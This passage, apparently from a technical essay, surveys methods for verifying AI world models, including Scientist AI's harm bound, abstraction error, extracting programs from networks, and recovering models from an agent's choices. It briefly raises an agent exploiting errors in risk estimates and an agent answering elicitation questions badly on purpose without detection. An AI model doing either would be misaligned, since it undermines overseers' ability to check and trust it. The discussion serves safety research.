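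Such gaps can cause larger errors for a cautious verifier than for one that uses the average. Suppose the sampler misses a theory with weight 0.001 that predicts a collision with probability 0.1. The average predicted risk falls by only 0.0001, but the maximum may fall from 0.1 to nearly zero. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. They also ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the estimated risk.

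In their 2024 proposal, Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers on a separate scale from 0 to 10. Inference that converges only in the limit is at Level 6. They write that strong guarantees need at least Level 8, which requires a known bound on what the verifier has missed after a finite time.

### Into words and back

To reduce the risk from insufficient training or sampling, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that people can inspect. Their example is a requirement that a theory can be translated into natural language and back with minimal error.

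For instance, a translator could turn the *Water* program into "half of stops on a wet floor are long, and 1 in 100 on a dry floor are". A second translator would then write a program from this sentence alone. If the new program makes the same predictions as the original, the theory passes. A formula with 400 fitted coefficients would probably fail, because any short description would leave out most of them. The learner could exclude theories that fail, or lower their priors according to how much their predictions changed.

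A successful round trip shows that the words contain enough information to rebuild the theory, but not that a person would understand them correctly. A misnamed variable, such as a `floor_wet` that really depends on the clock, would pass the test if both translators made the same mistake. Training them separately makes this less likely. The requirement could also exclude the true theory if nobody can express it briefly in words.

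### Scientist AI

Bengio's broader design, Scientist AI, centres on a predictor that estimates the probability of statements in natural language and has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) gives a mathematical argument that such a predictor would be safe.

A model that learns to imitate text may also learn to imitate people's goals and lies. Scientist AI would therefore label its training data. "The brochure said in 2025 that the floor is non-slip" is a *communication act*, which records only that somebody made the claim. "The floor is non-slip" is a separate statement, whose truth is a latent variable that the predictor must infer. One fact about the floor can explain the brochure, the test stops and the nurses' complaints, and the paper argues that this favors representing the fact over merely predicting what people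 will say about it.

A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that may help answer a question. Asked whether the cart will stop in time, it might propose "the floor is wet" and "the polish is new". The predictor estimates the probability of each, then averages its answer over the combinations of true and false statements. People can read the proposed statements, much as they could read the theories that survive the round trip.

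The design also forbids rewarding a predictor during training for the effects of its answers. Researchers may train it to predict that an announcement would cause a panic, but they may not select it because its announcements prevented one. During use, a separate guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with saying nothing.

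The main theorem concerns the risk that training nevertheless produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit despite the guardrail. It groups predictors into bands with similar training error. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. At every stage of training,

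$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C\,R .$$

If *R* is one in a million and *C* is 100, the probability is at most one in 10,000. The proof is short because it assumes that a finite *C* exists. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can calculate either number directly in practice, so the argument depends on their reasons for thinking both are small.

They expect *R* to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users only if the predictor guarding it misjudges 100 critical messages to each user. If 1 per cent of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

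They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network's errors often have a common cause. A predictor that wrongly treats flattery as harmless might make all 10,000 errors because of that one mistake, and such predictors may not be rare. They accept in an appendix that their argument for rarity can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where predictors vary a lot without much effect on training error. Testers could refute a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

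The paper acknowledges several limits. It measures safety against the exact posterior, not the real world, so if the data contain nothing about a new floor polish, an honest predictor may still underestimate the danger. Many answers that are each acceptable could together pose a serious risk, and somebody has to check or assume that they don't. The theorem doesn't cover misuse, harm from honest mistakes, agents built on top of the predictor, or several predictors that interact. Knowledge that the network can't or doesn't put into words may also remain hidden. The paper specifies what data labelling must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, and leaves the empirical tests to later work.

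### Whether Bayes adds anything

In the forum discussion of the 2024 proposal, Ryan Greenblatt argued that the Bayesian part of Bengio's plan adds little. A prior over neural networks favours the kinds of network that training tends to produce. If training tends to pick up a misleading pattern, many networks in the posterior will have picked it up too. Sampling from that posterior should then be much like using an *ensemble*, a set of separately trained networks whose answers are compared. If some other prior would do better, he asked, why not train an ordinary network in a way that favours the same solutions? He also doubted that a system could ever act if it had to satisfy the most cautious of a million models.

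Greenblatt thought that if researchers had readable theories that predict well, a simple ensemble of them would provide most of the benefit. Without such theories, he saw no reason why sampling from a posterior would help if the same thing was hidden in all the sampled models.

Skalse replied that neural networks don't reliably keep track of every pattern that fits their training data. In his examples, a network that was supposed to distinguish types of tank learned to distinguish day from night, and an agent trained to collect coins learned to go right. He said ensembles don't seem to help much in practice. He answered the worry about a million models by saying that they can differ in the details and still match on what matters, just as nobody can guess the floor plan of a randomly chosen building, but it almost certainly has a door.

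He agreed that with a neural-network prior, a Bayesian learner should in the limit behave like a large ensemble. But it might need far less computation than a large enough ensemble, and mathematical guarantees might be easier to prove for it. It might also make it easier to ask what follows from a very unlikely event, and its prior might be one that people can read and change. He called these benefits speculative until somebody had a concrete algorithm. Greenblatt thought that only the readable prior mattered, and that it didn't require Bayesian methods.

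The harm bound supports Skalse's point about guarantees, because it depends on the prior probability of the true theory, and an ensemble of five trained networks has no such prior. But the bound needs the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for large models, and the bandit experiment didn't include an ensemble. Greenblatt's objection therefore still seems right for neural networks. It is weaker for short causal theories like *Night* and *Water*, where the engineers choose the prior and can see which test would tell the theories apart.

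### When the true theory is missing

Both of Bengio's papers assume that the true theory is in the hypothesis space, the set of theories that the learner considers. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong if it isn't. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two theories, that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time or 40 per cent. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60 per cent theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 for one side is ordinary, and it makes the odds about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of the theory that predicts more of that side. The learner is then almost certain of a false theory, and with more tosses it will keep switching between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

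If every theory the learner considers leaves out a relevant cause, neither more data nor choosing the worst plausible theory will fix the problem. Suppose the cart slides in 0.5 per cent of stops on dry floors and 20 per cent on wet ones, and that 5 per cent of stops are on wet floors. The overall rate is about 1.5 per cent. If the learner considers only constant rates of 1 and 3 per cent, it will settle on 1 per cent as data accumulate. Even the 3 per cent theory puts the risk on wet floors at less than a sixth of its real value.

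Bengio and colleagues reply that their hypothesis space contains every causal model that somebody could write in words, mathematics or code, which should include any known scientific theory. This makes a missing theory much less likely, but it also makes the priors tiny. If each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior, a theory that takes 100 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. The earlier bound covers this theory with 95 per cent confidence only if α is below about 4 × 10⁻³².

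Data can exclude false theories even at that threshold. If each record is twice as probable under the true theory as under a false one with the same prior, about 105 records are enough. But no number of records can exclude a theory that differs from the truth only in situations that have never occurred, such as the theory that the floor polish becomes slippery above 35°C. So the verifier would stop the cart on the first hot day. The 2024 harm-bound paper lists this overcaution as an open problem and suggests that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour.

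It also suggests theories that describe only part of the world, so no single theory has to be right about everything. Infra-Bayesian learners already work this way, though the efficient ones cover only simple problems. In the example with two constant slide rates, the engineers could discover their mistake by counting slides on wet and dry floors separately, if someone had recorded whether the floor was wet.

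## Neural world models that can be checked or turned into code

A neural network trained on the cart's camera images might account for wet floors even if nobody recorded which floors were wet, because wet floors shine and later images show the cart sliding farther. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called the *latent state*, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the cart's action. But the numbers aren't labeled, so an engineer can't look up which of them stands for water, if any does.

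The network may also lose information that matters for safety. Wang and colleagues point out that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in which actions are safe. If the cart's reward depends only on delivery time, predicting it doesn't require the cart's model to distinguish a patient's foot from a dropped towel, as long as neither slows the cart.

### Bounding what a network can predict

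A verifier can analyse the network itself by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron outputs 2*a* − *b*, or zero if that is negative, and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Its output lies between 0 and 2. Repeating this for every neuron gives a range guaranteed to contain the network's prediction.

The range is sound but often much too wide, because the calculation treats the neurons' ranges as independent. Suppose two neurons both output *x*, which is between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The third neuron always outputs 0, but its calculated range is −1 to 1.

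Long predictions make this worse because the output range of one step becomes the input range of the next. If each step widens the range by 10 per cent, it is 2.6 times as wide after 10 steps and 117 times as wide after 50, only 12.5 seconds into the cart's run. Even a tight range bounds only what the network predicts, which may differ from what happens in the corridor.

### A small model beside the network

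Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, avoid long calculations on the network by training a much smaller model alongside it. They start with a controller that has already learned its task and train three things: an encoder that turns each situation into a short string of bits, a Markov decision process whose states are those strings, and a simpler policy that chooses actions from the string alone. In most of their tests the small model has at most a few thousand states, so a checker can go through all of them.

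The guarantees apply only to the simpler policy, so engineers would have to use it instead of the original controller. In the tests, it performed about as well as the original and sometimes better.

Some of the bits are reserved for labels that the specification uses, such as "unsafe". Somebody still has to supply the correct labels, but the encoder copies them instead of learning them, so training can't blur the distinction between a collision and a near miss.

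The remaining question is how far the small model differs from the real environment. Delgrange and colleagues measure this with an abstraction error:

$$L_P=\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\; W\big(\phi P(\cdot\mid s,a),\; \bar P(\cdot\mid \phi(s),a)\big).$$

Here φ is the encoder, *P* gives the real transition probabilities and *P̄* gives those of the small model. The first distribution comes from taking a real step and then encoding the result, the second from encoding first and then taking a step in the small model. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement of probability (amount times distance) needed to turn one distribution into the other. The formula averages this distance over the situations the simpler policy encounters. Exact sound abstraction makes the same comparison, but requires the small model's possible outcomes to include the encoded real outcome every time.

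In the earlier example, a braking cart slides into the crossing with probability 0.01 on a dry floor and 0.03 on a wet one, and one floor in ten is wet. Suppose the small model merges the two floors and uses the average, 0.012. It is off by 0.002 on dry floors and by 0.018 on wet ones, so the abstraction error is 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.018 = 0.0036. This error looks small even though the model understates the risk on wet floors by more than half.

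### What a small error implies

The theorem that links the two models uses a discount factor γ, a number below 1. A failure *t* steps ahead counts as γᵗ of a failure, so distant failures matter less. With *L*_R for the average error in predicted reward, the average gap between a situation and its counterpart in the small model satisfies

$$\text{average gap}\;\le\;\frac{L_R+\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

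The gap limits how much any discounted probability of failure can differ between the two. Dividing by 1 − γ allows for errors that accumulate from step to step, and multiplies them by 100 when γ = 0.99.

If every step of the cart's model had an error of 0.0036, the bound would be about 0.36. If a checker then found a discounted collision probability of 0.0004 in the small model, the theorem would guarantee only that the real one is below about 0.36, and only on average over the situations the cart visits. The guarantee is weakest for rare hazards. For a situation that takes up a thousandth of the cart's time, the gap between the real and modelled probabilities could be a thousand times larger than the average without breaking the bound. Delgrange and colleagues also bound the difference between two situations that share a code, but that bound is also weaker for rarer situations.

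Estimating the abstraction error from samples is awkward because each step shows only one of the outcomes that could have followed. A simple method is to run the policy, record the probability the small model assigned to each outcome that occurred, and average one minus that probability. If the distance between any two different codes is 1, this average never underestimates the error in the long run. But it counts real randomness as error, so a perfect model of a fair coin would have an estimated error of 0.5.

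The estimate also needs a margin for sampling error. With *N* independent steps and 95 per cent confidence, a standard margin is √(ln 20 / (2*N*)). This is 0.01 for about 15,000 steps and 0.0001 for about 150 million.

Delgrange and colleagues tested their method on five standard control problems and calculated high-probability upper limits on the errors. Failure meant reaching an unsafe position when balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, not reaching the goal when driving a weak car up a hill or swinging up a jointed arm, and not staying in a safe region when holding a pendulum upright. The last column shows the result of putting their error limits into the formula above with γ = 0.99.

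| Task | States in the small model | Limit on abstraction error | Discounted failure probability in the small model | Bound on the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 0.032 | 40 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 0 | 39 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 0.002 | 68 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 0.070 | 15 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 0.035 | 56 |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so all five bounds are vacuous. Guaranteeing an average gap of at most 0.01 would require an abstraction error of about 0.0001, less than a thousandth of the best result in the table.

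A smaller γ tightens the bound but gives less weight to later events. With γ = 0.5, the LunarLander bound falls to about 0.17, but a crash ten steps ahead counts only about a thousandth as much as an immediate one. Even with γ = 0.99, a collision at the end of the cart's 400-step run would count less than a fiftieth as much as an immediate one.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, a later paper by Delgrange, describes current estimates of abstraction error as conservative and often static, because they assume the data keep coming from the same situations. In its example, a warehouse robot trained mainly in one corridor discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. Delgrange wants agents to update their error estimates as they move, so that a verifier can mark the shortcut as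 uncertified.

He also suggests building on *safe policy improvement*, in which an agent keeps every model that fits its data and adopts a new policy only if it does better than the old one under every one of those models. Existing methods need a lot of data and work mainly for small problems. Recent theorems extend the idea to neural networks, but he says they don't yet include a practical algorithm for using the world model to act.

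For now, a verifier can use these small models to look for faults, much as Jeannin and colleagues did with their flight model, but can't use them to guarantee that the real system is safe.

### From a network to a program

Another approach is to work out what a trained network has learned and write it down as code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, automated this for small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry a memory forward. Their software trained a network on a task, simplified it, looked for bits or whole numbers in its memory, and searched for formulas that described how these changed. It then wrote the result as a Python program. It solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed when asked for programs directly. GPT-4 solved 30 of the 62.

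One task was to add two binary numbers digit by digit. A network that does this has to store only whether to carry a one, and the extracted program contained a variable for the carry.

Suppose engineers want to prove that such a program matches its network. Testing every pair of ten-digit binary numbers would take about a million runs and wouldn't prove anything about longer numbers. But the network's memory values have only two meanings, "carry" and "don't carry", and there are four possible pairs of digits, which makes eight cases. The engineers can draw a region around the memory values for each meaning, then check that in each case, a single step from anywhere in that case's region gives the right output and ends in the right region. If they also check the memory's initial value, the proof covers numbers of any length. Range calculations are much more promising here than for long predictions,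 because each covers only one step.

For a world model, however, a perfect match between the program and the network would not show that the program is right about the world, because it would also copy the network's mistakes, such as a rule that brakes weaken after 10 p.m. The program's advantage is that an engineer could notice such a rule and test it.

Predicting camera images is also far more complex than binary addition, which has a short exact program. A network that predicts images of a hospital corridor may use thousands of approximate regularities that no short program reproduces. Language models have written larger programs, such as PoE-World's, from recorded gameplay rather than by extracting them from a network.

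*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that if people could extract an advanced AI's world model, they could keep only that model and either train a new policy on it or write a search procedure by hand. The old system's goals would then play no part. The essay offers no experiments to support this.

A verifier could use an extracted program today for a small component with discrete behaviour, such as a learned rule for when a door sensor counts as triggered. The program would need the same evidence from the ward as one written by a person or a language model.

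### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Researchers can sometimes recover a world model without looking inside the network. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment behaves. The proof includes a procedure for reconstructing the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices.

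Suppose engineers want to know the probability *p* that the cart's brakes slip in an emergency stop. They give the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

- Press button A, then make *n* emergency stops with at most *k* slips.
- Press button B, then make *n* emergency stops with more than *k* slips.

A competent agent chooses the option more likely to succeed, and the first button it presses shows which one it chose. If *n* is 100 and the brakes slip 30 per cent of the time, a perfect agent presses B for values of *k* well below 30 and A for values well above. The engineers find the value of *k* at which the agent switches and divide it by *n* to estimate *p*. They need only the first press, so nobody has to carry out the stops. Asking similar questions about every state, action and next state yields a complete model.

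The accuracy depends on two properties of the agent. Its failure rate δ means that it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, and *n* is now the largest number of subgoals for which this holds. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, a probability of 0.3 can be estimated to within about 0.07. For a slip rate of 0.0001, the error could be as high as 0.0015, fifteen times the rate. Reducing that error to 0.0001 would require an agent that can handle goals with about 22,000 subgoals. Richens and colleagues note that imperfect agents need not learn rare transitions at all, which is a serious limitation for safety work.

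The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent fully observes the current state and that the probabilities never change. It also requires every state to be reachable from every other. An irreversible injury violates this condition, so a model of the cart would have to treat collisions separately.

To test the method, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of the agents. Even so, the recovered models' average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. This is encouraging, but a verifier needs to know the largest error as well as the average.

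*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), which ARIA funded, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that can't see the whole state, provided that the failure rate is below one half. It also gives a method with simpler questions for agents that don't randomise. For the brakes, the agent would choose between one slip at the next stop and a long series of stops without a slip. At a slip rate of 0.0001, the two are equally likely when the series has about 92,000 stops.

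If the agent can plan for a series of at most 1,000 stops, a perfect agent always prefers the clean series, and the method estimates the slip rate as zero. The error limit is then about 0.005, so a careful verifier would use that figure instead of zero.

Cifuentes points out that, oddly, his result applies even to an agent whose observations reveal nothing, because the goals refer to the real states and the agent can satisfy them by moving at random. The agent has to know the odds to choose its first action, but it may reach the goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent would not need to know the underlying world.

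### Why a recovered model may be unreadable

A model recovered this way is a table of probabilities. For the test environment, the table has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 entries. For a cart with 10,000 states and 3 actions, it would have 300 million, with no explanation of why any entry has its value. The table also leaves some questions of cause and effect open. If floor moisture and brake temperature change in the same step, Richens and colleagues' result doesn't generally show which affects the other.

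The people who ask the questions supply any meaning in the table, because they need a list of states before they can state a goal. They can ask about wet floors only if "wet floor" is on the list, so the method can't reveal that the agent has learned about a slippery new polish that nobody else has thought of.

Richens and colleagues hope that such methods will help with AI systems whose abilities go beyond our own models of the world. Their theorem supports Dalrymple and colleagues' argument that capable AI implies accurate world models, but it doesn't resolve Greenblatt's doubt about whether people could read those models.

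The failure rate is also hard to establish, because it compares the agent with the best possible one, whose success depends on the probabilities the engineers want to find. The theorem also would not cover an agent that answered these questions badly on purpose, and perhaps no one would notice. For now, the safest use is to compare the recovered figures with measurements. If an agent behaves as though the brakes slip more often on one corridor than they do in the logs, the engineers know where to run more tests.

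### Whether learned variables correspond to real ones

Researchers can ask which training methods are certain to produce a variable that stands for wetness, instead of searching a trained network for one. A variable is *identifiable* if the data and the training method determine it, apart from harmless changes such as different units.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies this for LeJEPA, a way of training networks on images or video. LeJEPA trains the network to give related observations, such as neighbouring video frames, similar lists of numbers. It also pushes the overall distribution of the numbers towards a Gaussian (bell curve), because otherwise the network could give every frame the same list.

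Their main theorem makes strong assumptions about the real variables behind the images:

- They are independent of each other, and each changes independently of the rest.
- Their overall distribution stays the same over time.
- Each new value is a fixed fraction ρ of the old one plus independent random noise.
- Each follows a Gaussian distribution.

The theorem also assumes that the network outputs as many numbers as there are real variables and that training succeeds perfectly. The learned numbers are then the real variables up to a rotation or reflection.

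The proof depends on how fast different features change. If ρ = 0.9, a real variable has a correlation of 0.9 between one frame and the next. A quadratic function of it has a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81, and a cubic one 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes the learned features of neighbouring frames less alike, and training removes it.

A rotation can still hide what people want to know. Suppose the real variables are the cart's speed error *z*₁ and the floor's grip *z*₂, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The network might learn

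$$h_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

The grip is (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2, not either number alone. Engineers can find this combination by measuring the grip on a few floors, and under the theorem's assumptions it remains correct on every other floor.

Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among worlds that satisfy the more general conditions, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which training is guaranteed to recover the variables without bending them. They checked the proofs in Lean, assuming some standard background results.

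Several of these assumptions do not hold in the hospital. The number of people at a crossing is a whole number, a floor may be either wet or dry, and wet floors are more common at certain hours. A separate theorem allows for imperfect training, but it still assumes a Gaussian world and limits only the average squared error.

An experiment with a simulated two-jointed arm shows how much the data matter. When Klindt and colleagues drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, a linear formula explained about 95 per cent of the variation in the learned numbers. When they instead used recordings of a trained controller, a linear formula never explained more than half, although one joint was still fairly easy to read off in some runs. The controller's movements broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which violation caused the drop.

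They recommend collecting data with movements close to a random walk. That is easy in a simulator, but a hospital can't let a cart wander at random among patients, so its logs would look much more like the recordings of the trained controller.

The paper also proves that planning with the learned numbers works as well as planning with the real ones, but only for cost functions that a rotation doesn't change. A rule such as "brake earlier when the grip is low" refers to one particular variable, so engineers have to find the grip among the learned numbers before they can write the rule. The theory doesn't cover the effects of actions. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) studies what a network can identify when it predicts those effects. *DSReg* (2026) aims to remove the rotation, so that each learned number matches one real variable, though the order and signs may differ.

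Even then, somebody has to measure real floors to find out which number represents grip. A verifier could use that number today as it would use a reading from a new sensor. Engineers would compare it with a friction meter's readings on floors not used in the fitting, including wet ones, and put an error bound they can justify into the world model. For friction, they could also install the meter and use its readings instead.
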